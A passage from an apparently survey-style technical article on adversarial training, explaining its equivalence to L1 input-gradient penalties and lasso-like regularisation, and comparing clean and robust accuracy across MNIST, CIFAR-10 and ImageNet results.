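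The methods differ when there are more inputs than examples, so that many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. The lasso reaches a perfect fit only in the limit as λ goes to zero, whereas adversarial training reaches the one with the smallest L1 norm at every budget below a threshold. In the expanded loss, a small error near a perfect fit adds an amount proportional to ε, while smaller weights reduce the loss by an amount proportional to ε², so at small budgets the perfect fit has the lower loss. A small budget therefore does not stop a linear model with many inputs from fitting the noise in its training labels.

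### Noise and large samples

Choosing λ well for the lasso requires knowing how noisy the labels are. Adversarial training partly avoids this problem because its coefficient contains |r|, which grows with the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that a budget proportional to √(log p / N), for p inputs and N examples, gives an error bound of the same order as a lasso tuned to the noise level, even though the budget doesn't depend on that level.

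In *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, Zuo (2018) found the same automatic scaling in generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. As N grows and the budget shrinks like 1/√N, the estimated weights behave almost like the lasso's, except that the penalty is multiplied by the average absolute error of the true model. For logistic regression, the absolute error is σ(−m), the factor that made the penalty fade in the worked example. Zuo also found an additional bias when positive and negative errors do not balance out across the inputs. This bias disappears in linear regression with symmetric noise but can persist in logistic regression.

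*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves that if the attack budget shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the sample size, training sets the weights of irrelevant inputs to exactly zero with positive probability, even in the limit. However, the probability of identifying exactly the right set of inputs stays below 1 however large the sample. Limiting the attack by its Euclidean length instead does not produce these exact zeros.

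Their remedy is to fit the model normally first, and then let the attacker change each input by an amount inversely proportional to its estimated weight. Inputs that seem irrelevant face the largest perturbations, and the probability of identifying exactly the relevant inputs tends to 1. In a simulated linear regression with ten inputs, three of them relevant, this two-step method reduced the error in the weights at N = 1,000 from 0.050 to 0.025. A budget of 1/N, which is close to ordinary fitting, did almost as well at N = 1,000, with an error of 0.030, and better at N = 100, with 0.090 against 0.161 for the two-step method.

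These guarantees depend on a budget that shrinks as data accumulate. A shrinking budget makes sense for estimating weights, but an attacker does not get weaker because the defender has collected more examples. With a fixed budget, the weights generally remain biased however large the sample is.

### Extensions and practical use

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) compared adversarial training, using a default budget calculated from the inputs and simulated noise, with a lasso tuned by cross-validation (repeated fitting and testing on different parts of the data). In predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, adversarial training explained 35% of the variance and the lasso 38%. Under an attack with a budget of 0.2, adversarial training did better on all seven regression datasets. On the diabetes data, it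 still explained 20% of the variance, compared with 4% for the lasso.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the closed form to kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a transformed and possibly infinite set of features. The attacker perturbs these features instead of the raw input, which keeps the inner maximisation exact. The loss again has a norm inside the bracket with the residual. With a default budget, the method often did about as well as standard kernel regression tuned by cross-validation.

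Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connected budgets for single examples with budgets for the whole training set. At one end of their family of methods is adversarial training, where every example gets the same full budget. At the other end, the attacker can perturb some examples more than others within an overall limit. This gives the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso designed to work without knowledge of the noise level. They proved that the whole family works without that knowledge and has error bounds that shrink at the same rates. For linear classifiers, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a penalty that combines the L1 and Euclidean norms and also favours sparse weights.

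Training can still be slow when the attack is exact. The adversarial loss of logistic regression is convex, so it has no false minima, but it has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and sparse solutions lie on those kinks. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues point out that the error bound for gradient descent with the gradient-sign attack shrinks only as 1/√k after k steps. They replaced ‖w‖₁ with an extra variable and a constraint, which removes the kinks and improves the rate to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. Their solvers also converged faster in practice, but handle only two classes, and they left a multiclass version to future work.

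## Why the attack penalises the input gradient of a deep network

The loss of a deep network under attack has no simple closed form like the one for logistic regression. When the budget is small, however, the linear approximation that led to the gradient-sign attack also approximates this loss as the clean loss plus a gradient penalty, a term that grows with the size of the input gradient g.

### From the attacked loss to a penalty

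To first order, the gradient-sign attack raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, so

L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁.

In the 2014 objective, the clean loss therefore appears in both parts, with weights α and 1 − α that add up to 1, and the whole objective is approximately

L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)ε‖g‖₁.

With α = 0.5, the penalty has a weight of ε/2, and training on attacked inputs alone would raise it to ε. For small budgets, gradient-sign training therefore amounts to adding a penalty to the loss, which makes it a regulariser in the older, narrower sense too.

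Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for attacks limited by any norm, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs is the same as adding ε/2 times the dual norm of g to the clean loss, up to an error that shrinks faster than ε. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles, in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Data Gradient Regularization*, likewise treat training on such mixtures and several older penalties as instances of one gradient-regularised objective.

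Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the proposition by training CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture with either the attack or the gradient penalty, at a range of strengths. At matching strengths, the two methods produced networks with nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and clean accuracy. This is good evidence for the equivalence, although the researchers measured vulnerability with a weak attack.

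The proposition compares the two objectives at fixed parameters, but two objectives can be close at all parameter values and still have different minima. *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks* (2021) established a rigorous version of the link for residual networks, and *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) raises this problem for that version too.

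*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* gives a partial answer by proving a theorem about two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer. The theorem concerns the limit in which the numbers of examples and hidden units grow while the attack budget and the weight decay shrink together, for instance as n^(−1/3) for n examples and n hidden units. In this limit, training selects a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. If several classifiers achieve it, training selects one that minimises the average L1 norm of the output's input gradient plus a multiple of a complexity measure based on the weights, so even a vanishingly small attack affects which of them is chosen. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that differs from the usual min-max problem when the loss is cross-entropy, though the two gave very similar results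 in experiments.

### Why a max-norm attack gives an L1 penalty

The penalty contains the dual of whichever norm limits the attacker. The table shows this for the earlier example, with gradient (0.3, −0.2, 0.05) and a budget of 0.1.

| What the budget limits | Best perturbation | Norm of g in the penalty | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate (max norm) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | L1, 0.55 | 0.055 |
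| Euclidean length | (0.082, −0.055, 0.014) | Euclidean, 0.364 | 0.036 |
| Sum of absolute coordinates (L1 norm) | (0.1, 0, 0) | Max, 0.3 | 0.030 |

A max-norm budget applies to each coordinate separately, so every entry of g contributes in full. Under the L1 norm, the coordinates share the budget, and the attacker gains most by using all of it on the largest entry. A Euclidean budget lies in between. The dot product of δ and g equals their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points along g, and the penalty is g's length.

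The three gains are not directly comparable, because the same budget allows a different amount of change in each norm. Changing each of n coordinates by ε produces a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√n. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scaled their Euclidean budgets up by √n, the results for the L1 and Euclidean penalties almost coincided. Across their networks, the average L1 norm of g was nearly proportional to its average Euclidean norm, so shrinking one also shrinks the other. This proportionality is expected if the entries of g behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size.

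The choice of norm affects which entries shrink. In the experiments of *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, training on max-norm attacks made the input gradients sparser, with more entries close to zero, and larger attack budgets strengthened the effect. Neither training on Euclidean attacks nor weight decay made them sparser.

### What a smaller input gradient does to the network

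A small ‖g‖₁ means the loss is nearly flat around x. The penalty therefore favours functions that change slowly near the training examples, and rules out some that fit the same examples by changing sharply between them.

The L1 norm also penalises reliance on many weak features. Suppose one network's gradient has 3,072 entries of 0.01 and another's has 31 entries of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Their L1 norms are almost equal, at about 31. The first gradient has a Euclidean norm of only 0.55, against 5.6 for the second, so a Euclidean penalty would penalise it very little. But an attacker who can change every pixel does about as much damage to either network. Under the L1 penalty, training tends to remove a weak dependence on a pixel unless it lowers the classification loss by at least as much as it raises the penalty.

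Measurements on large image classifiers fit this description. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared an ordinary Swin Transformer, a modern image network, with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. The L1 norm of g averaged 3,892 in the ordinary network and 37 in the adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, the norm averaged 11 on images where a ten-step attack failed and 76 on those where it succeeded.

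The gradients also differed in where they were large. In the ordinary network, they tended to be smaller at the edges of objects and shapes than in flat regions of the image. The adversarially trained network and a network trained with an explicit gradient penalty both showed the reverse pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with image edges, without penalising their size. This network kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 0% for the ordinary network and 56.2% for the adversarially trained one. The result suggests that where a network is sensitive matters, as well as how sensitive it is in total.

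The penalty does not reliably flatten the network itself, because it acts on the gradient of the loss, which also shrinks when a correct prediction becomes more confident. Training can therefore lower the penalty while the class scores stay just as sensitive to the input. The penalty in logistic regression fades for the same reason. Jacobian regularisation instead penalises the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the input. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses this regulariser as an upper bound on the first-order attacked loss.

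The other weakness is that training applies the penalty only at the training examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The gap widened with the number of pixels. A network can therefore be much more sensitive to small changes in new images than in the ones it trained on.

### Why random noise gives a weaker penalty

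Random noise has no first-order penalty, because its first-order effects on the loss cancel on average. If each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, independently of the others, the first effect that survives averaging comes from the second derivatives of the loss. Write H for the matrix of these second derivatives with respect to the input. The average loss rises by about

(ε²/2)(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ).

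The entries of H off the diagonal drop out because the signs of different coordinates are independent.

This sum is awkward to minimise directly because it contains second derivatives, which can be negative. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for training purposes the sum reduces to a term that contains only first derivatives and is never negative.

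Suppose the loss is the squared error ½(f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the network's output. Each diagonal entry of H is then the squared slope of f in that coordinate plus f(x) − y times the second derivative of f. A network that fits well predicts the average label for inputs like x, so its errors cancel on average and the second term disappears. The remaining penalty is ε²/2 times the squared Euclidean norm of f's gradient. Penalties on the squared size of a function's derivatives belong to the classical family of Tikhonov regularisers.

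The gradient-sign attack can raise the loss far more than random noise of the same size per coordinate. For a linear f with 784 inputs, a slope of 0.01 in each, a prediction error of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the attack raises the loss by 0.39 to first order, while the noise raises it by 0.0004 on average. This explains why training with noise in the 2014 experiments left the networks about as vulnerable as before.

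### Penalising the gradient directly

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed an explicit gradient penalty in 1991, long before the work on adversarial examples in deep networks. Their aim was better accuracy on new data, and they penalised the squared Euclidean norm. The method, double backpropagation, works as follows when the penalty is the L1 norm:

1. Run the network forward on the clean input x and compute the loss.
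2. Run backpropagation to the input to obtain g, and keep a record of the operations that produced it.
3. Add the absolute values of g's entries, multiply the sum by the penalty weight, and add the result to the loss.
4. Run backpropagation from this total to the parameters, through the forward pass and also through the recorded backward pass.

The last step differentiates a quantity that is itself a derivative. The network never trains on a perturbed input.

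Gradient-sign training reaches a similar penalty without the second differentiation. Writing s for sign(g), one can rearrange the 2014 objective into

L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)ε × [L(θ, x + εs, y) − L(θ, x, y)]/ε.

This is exact. The fraction is the average slope of the loss between x and the corner of the box, whereas ‖g‖₁ is the slope at x. The 2014 method is therefore a gradient penalty that estimates the slope using a finite difference whose step is the whole budget.

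In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) deliberately used finite differences, with a much shorter step. They computed g, used it to choose a direction, evaluated the loss a short distance away in that direction, and penalised the square of the estimated slope. Like gradient-sign training, their method treats the direction as a constant when it updates the parameters. It ran about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10.

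The squared norm comes from a different model of the attacker. Suppose the attacker has no fixed limit on perturbation size, but maximises the increase in loss minus t²/(2c), where t is the size of the perturbation. To first order, a perturbation of size t can raise the loss by t times the dual norm of g, so the best size is c times that norm and the net gain is c/2 times the norm squared. Larger gradients therefore lead to larger perturbations, which makes the penalty grow faster than the norm itself.

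Their CIFAR-10 results against max-norm attacks are below. For each of 1,000 images, they used whichever of four attacks succeeded with the smallest change.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Squared L1 penalty, weight 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Squared L1 penalty, weight 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
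| Seven-step attack, budget 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step attack, budget 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman called the penalty competitive with adversarial training. It took about half the time, but the network trained on the seven-step attack at 2/255 had a lower error than either penalised network in all three error columns. On ImageNet, a Euclidean penalty raised training time from 20 hours to about 33. It cut the top-5 error at 2/255 from 90% to 53%, while at 8/255 the error stayed at 96%. (Top-5 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring guesses.)

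### The 2024 ImageNet result

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to matching adversarial training on ImageNet, using ordinary double backpropagation and the unsquared L1 norm. They gave the clean loss a weight of 0.8 and the penalty a weight of 1.2ε, with ε = 4/255. Relative to the clean loss, this penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the one that training only on attacked inputs creates, to first order. Both robust networks in the table started from the same kind of pretrained Swin Transformer, and the accuracies under attack were measured with AutoAttack.

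| Training | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Three-step attack | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4ε and lowering the clean loss's weight to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and a budget of 8/255, the penalty gave 39.6% robust accuracy and 77.7% clean accuracy, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for adversarial training.

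The explicit penalty saves no computation over gradient-sign training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count forward and backward passes through the network and get two for ordinary training, five for the penalty and eight for the three-step attack. By the same count, a single-step attack needs four. The penalty was more stable than single-step training. In their experiment, the robustness of single-step training with a random start peaked slightly below that of the penalty and then collapsed.

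An explicit penalty can also help where attacked inputs have no reliable label. For example, when a model rates image quality, a perturbation may change the picture's actual quality, so the original score may no longer be correct. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), which covers defences for such models, notes that standard adversarial training does not apply to them directly. One adaptation estimates a new quality score for each attacked image. A gradient penalty does not need these estimates because it uses only the original images and their scores.

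### Why the penalty needs smooth activations

Earlier studies had found explicit gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. They replaced the rectified linear units (ReLUs) in a pretrained ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative, either GELU or SiLU, and briefly retrained the network before applying the same training recipe to each version.

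| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: under AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

A ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The network's input gradient, g, depends on its weights and on which units have a slope of 1. When a parameter update switches a unit on or off, g can jump. Double backpropagation accounts for the changes in the weights but not for the switching, because the derivative of the ReLU's slope is zero everywhere except at an input of 0, where it does not exist. Gradient descent can therefore increase the penalty even when it follows the penalty's computed derivative. Adversarial training needs only first derivatives, and the choice of activation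 changed its robust accuracy by less than two points.

Gradient penalties have worked with ReLUs in other experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used them on small ReLU networks, as did Finlay and Oberman. Finite differences may help, since the loss a short distance from x reflects some of the ReLUs that switch on or off between x and that point. With the strong penalty used in the ImageNet experiment, the ReLU network lost most of its clean accuracy as well as its robustness, which looks like a failure of optimisation. Even the smooth networks needed an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each parameter separately, and a small initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training.

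Curvature penalties also constrain the choice of activation function. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a regulariser that includes the second derivatives of the class scores with respect to the network's internal features. These derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the term would vanish, and the method uses GELU instead.

More smoothness is not always better for robustness, however. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR networks with activations whose maximum second derivative they could adjust. Robust accuracy peaked when this maximum was between about 4 and 10. It is 0.5 for SiLU, and ReLU is the limit as it goes to infinity. They ran each setting once. They also used attack-based training throughout, so the best range for an explicit gradient penalty could be different.

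### The second-order remainder

The next term of the expansion shows when the attack and the penalty stop being equivalent. With s = sign(g),

L(θ, x + εs, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁ + (ε²/2)sᵀHs.

The product sᵀHs adds up all the entries of H, each multiplied by the gradient's signs at its two coordinates. It measures curvature along the attack, or how fast the slope changes as the input moves from x towards the corner of the box. The remainder is negligible when ε|sᵀHs| is much smaller than 2‖g‖₁. Halving the budget ε halves the remainder relative to the penalty.

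The first-order approximation leaves some remainder even for a linear model, because the cross-entropy loss is curved. In the logistic regression example with a margin of 2.5, the clean loss was 0.079 and the attacked loss was 0.180. Adding the gradient penalty to the clean loss gives 0.145, and including the second-order term gives 0.172.

In a ReLU network, H doesn't capture the bends, because they occur at kinks. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 1 as a single input increases from x, and the slope jumps to 51 once the input has moved by 0.02. At x, the gradient is 1 and the second derivative is zero. With ε = 0.03, the expansion gives a rise in loss of 0.03, but the actual rise is 0.53.

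Finlay and Oberman handled both kinds of bend with one quantity, ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within the budget. If the loss is smooth, ω(ε) is at most ε² times a constant that depends on the curvature. A prediction is safe if the sum of the clean loss, the first-order gain and ω(ε) is below the level at which errors begin, so a small gradient alone is not enough for robustness. The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because ω(ε) has to be estimated from samples. For the network with the stronger L1 penalty, the estimated upper bound on error at a budget of 8/255 was 55.3%, but actual attacks raised the error to 58.7%.

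Adversarial training and the gradient penalty both seem to make the expansion more accurate. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured curvature at clean images as the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. It averaged about a million in the ordinary Swin Transformer, with enormous variation between images, and less than 1 in both robust networks. The gradient penalty reduced curvature about as much as adversarial training did, even though it contains no explicit curvature term.

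Very close to the clean image, the penalised network had a lower loss than the adversarially trained one. As the image was moved gradually towards the result of a five-step attack, the penalised network's gradient and curvature grew faster, and its loss became the higher of the two. This fits the growth in its robust accuracy deficit, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. However, the adversarially trained network was trained with a budget of 4/255, which may have given it an advantage at that budget.

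Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, found a similar limit with a penalty that uses no input derivatives. For a given input, a ReLU network acts as a linear map plus a constant, and this map depends on which units are active. By rewriting each layer's activation as a reflection, they found a few sensitive input directions from the forward pass alone. They then penalised the network's response along those directions.

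On MNIST, removing these directions from successful kinds of perturbation cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Each training epoch took as much computation as 2.8 steps of a multi-step attack. The resulting networks matched those trained with three-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and those trained with 40 steps up to 1.2%. They performed worse beyond those sizes, which Johnson and Rim attribute to perturbations leaving the region where the network is linear.

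A negative remainder causes the most trouble for gradient-sign training. Suppose ‖g‖₁ is 10 and ε is 0.03, so that the penalty should add 0.3 to the attacked loss. If sᵀHs is about −667, the second-order term subtracts 0.3. The loss at the corner then equals the clean loss, so the objective contains no penalty, even though the gradient at x is large and the loss may be high elsewhere in the box. For a CIFAR-10 image, sᵀHs is a sum of more than nine million terms, so an average of −0.00007 per term is enough. Single-step training can fail because it can lower the attacked loss by creating this negative curvature instead of flattening the network.

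## What the regularisation does to test accuracy

A gradient penalty makes a network less sensitive to small input changes, but it does not necessarily reduce mistakes on ordinary test images. Researchers call both effects "regularisation". Goodfellow and colleagues mainly meant lower clean test error, whereas those who study gradient penalties usually mean a smaller input gradient and judge it by robust accuracy. Adversarial training improved both clean and robust accuracy on MNIST in 2014, but on most other image datasets it raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

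### The 2014 results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues used the permutation-invariant version of MNIST, in which the network gets no information about which pixels are neighbours. They began with a maxout network that had 240 units per layer and already used dropout. Adversarial training reduced its clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. This is a difference of ten mistakes on 10,000 test images, which could easily be due to chance.

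The gain was larger in a network with 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, this network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, the error on held-out validation images levelled off and then improved very slowly, so the original rule of stopping after 100 epochs without improvement on those images no longer worked well. The error on attacked validation images had not levelled off, so the researchers used that error to choose the number of epochs, then retrained on all 60,000 training images. Of five runs with different random seeds, four had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%.

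This was the best result yet reported on this version of MNIST, though statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of a deep Boltzmann machine (a different kind of network) fine-tuned with dropout. The fall from 1.14% means about 36 fewer misclassified images, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the stopping rule also changed, so training on adversarial examples may not account for all of the improvement. The gain over the best ordinarily trained maxout network, which was the smaller one, is about 16 images.

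Adversarial training improved robustness far more than test accuracy, cutting the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still confident in the mistakes it made under attack, though its average confidence in them fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. Attacks computed on the ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by attacks computed on the adversarially trained network itself, so its own gradient may no longer have pointed towards the most damaging perturbation.

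### What the noise controls rule out

The networks trained on random noise stayed about as vulnerable to the attack as an ordinary network, which shows that not every perturbation of that size would have made them resistant.

The controls provide less evidence about clean error. Goodfellow and colleagues report that neither noise nor L1 weight decay reproduced the regularising effect, but give no clean error rates for the noise-trained networks. In another experiment, they trained a maxout network to stop assigning digits to images of pure Gaussian noise. It learned to do this perfectly, but its test error did not fall significantly.

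*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports ImageNet accuracy on clean images and under attack. An ordinary network had 76.8% clean accuracy and 39.0% under the gradient-sign attack at 4/255. Training with either of two kinds of random noise improved neither figure. Clean accuracy was 76.5% and 76.6%, and accuracy under attack was 36.6% and 36.0%.

### Perturbing hidden layers

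An attack can also perturb the activations of a hidden layer instead of the input, but early results conflict on which regularises better. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbing hidden layers gave the best regularisation in a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that perturbing only the input was usually better when the hidden units had no upper limit. Such a network can make its hidden activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly affects them. In networks whose units saturate, perturbing the input and perturbing the hidden layers worked about equally well.

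Maxout networks trained successfully when the vector of hidden activations was rotated, a perturbation they cannot offset by making the activations larger. However, rotation had a much weaker regularising effect than adding a perturbation to the input.

Perturbing the last hidden layer caused underfitting, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to limited capacity. They argued that adversarial training is clearly useful only if the model can learn to resist the attack. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around each training example. But only a linear layer and a softmax follow the last hidden layer, and a linear model cannot stay constant around every example while giving different examples different outputs.

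Logistic regression is consistent with this view, since gradient-sign training raised its clean error on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to about 4%. However, the approximation theorem guarantees only that a network of some size can represent a suitable function. It does not show that training will find that function, or that finding it would improve clean accuracy.

### Clean accuracy on harder datasets

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks against multi-step attacks with a range of budgets. They trained some networks only on attacked images and others on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, much as in the 2014 objective. The table gives the networks' accuracy on clean images.

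| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training | Half clean, half attacked | Attacked only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 99.22% | 98.99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% |

On MNIST, the gains at the smallest budget were 12 and 5 test images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell at every budget. Adding clean images recovered part of the lost accuracy, but at a budget of 8/255 it also reduced robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

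*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training on several perturbation budgets at once, a different mixture that gave less consistent results. Sampling clean images more often raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8% for a ResNet-18, and from 94.2% to 94.6% for a larger network. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by 1.4 points for the ResNet-18 but fell by 1.6 points for the larger network.

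Kurakin and colleagues found a smaller drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch with attacked images, drew the perturbation budgets at random up to 16/255, and gave the attacked images a weight of 0.3 in the loss. Their attack took a single sign step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, or from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper network. Accuracy under the same attack at 4/255 rose from 27.2% to 74.0% in the shallower network, but none of the single-step training they tried made networks resistant to multi-step attacks. In a shorter comparison, training on the standard gradient-sign attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 0.5 for the least-likely-class attack.

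Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models in recent benchmarks. Bunzel compared nearly all of the 186 robust models in VanillaBench with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. At the standard max-norm budgets, the robust models' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Counting only exact matches of architecture reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and barely changes the others. The newest models date from 2024.

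Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. One was an ImageNet model, and many of the ImageNet baselines used an older training recipe, which may be enough to explain a 0.4-point lead.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training the same network on the same schedule with more than twenty methods. For reference, Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 93.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

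| Training method (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient-sign | 69.2% | 37.3% |
| LIET, a recent single-step method | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| Multi-step, with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% |

The very low clean accuracy of plain gradient-sign training may be partly due to how Pan and Yao chose the final network. They kept the version that did best against a ten-step attack on validation images. Since a network trained this way can suddenly lose its robustness, that version may come from early in training.

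The methods also traded accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the method with the highest clean accuracy scored 59.8% on clean images and 11.9% under AutoAttack. The most robust method scored 44.8% on clean images and 19.9% under AutoAttack.

### Separate normalisation for attacked images

Adversarial examples can still raise clean accuracy on a large dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues attributed the usual drop in clean accuracy to batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images produce activations with different means and variances, so statistics computed over both describe neither group well.

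AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, one main and one auxiliary, and shares all other weights. In each training step, it computes the attack using the auxiliary set, runs the attacked images through that set and the clean images through the main one, and minimises the sum of the two losses. After training, it discards the auxiliary set.

The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet after training with a multi-step attack at 4/255. EfficientNets are a family of networks that range from the small B0 to the large B7.

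| Network | Ordinary training | Clean and attacked, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

AdvProp beat ordinary training on every network here except B0. B0 improved to 77.6% when the attack took one step with a budget of 1/255, and B7 reached 85.0% with the same attack. This is the gradient-sign attack with a random start added, so most of the gain in clean accuracy needs only one step.

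Xie and colleagues tested their explanation by running clean images through the auxiliary normalisation layers of the trained networks. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7% in B0 and from 85.2% to 83.3% in B7, although every other weight stayed the same. The smaller drop in B7 fits its success with shared normalisation. But shared normalisation hurt ResNet-200, which is also large, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Xie and colleagues suggested that architecture also matters and left the question open.

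Besides normalisation, training in stages can separate the two kinds of image. Xie and colleagues trained B7 on attacked images and then fine-tuned it on clean ones. It reached 84.8% accuracy, 0.3 points more than with ordinary training. The same procedure lowered the smaller B3's accuracy by 0.2 points.

AdvProp also raised B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, from 37.7% to 44.7%. This kind of generalisation differs from robust accuracy, because nobody chose the photographs' pixels to attack this network. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports 94.7% clean accuracy for AdvProp with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On corrupted images, AdvProp reached 82.9%, barely above the 82.7% of standard max-norm adversarial training, so separate normalisation added little there. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes that AdvProp requires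 much more computation for training.

Adversarial training has improved clean accuracy in other settings too. Xie and colleagues cite gains in semi-supervised image recognition, which combines a small labelled dataset with many unlabelled images. One method, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels because it searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's own predicted probabilities. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how VILLA, which perturbs the internal vectors representing images and text, improved results on tasks such as answering questions about pictures.

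### Budget and capacity

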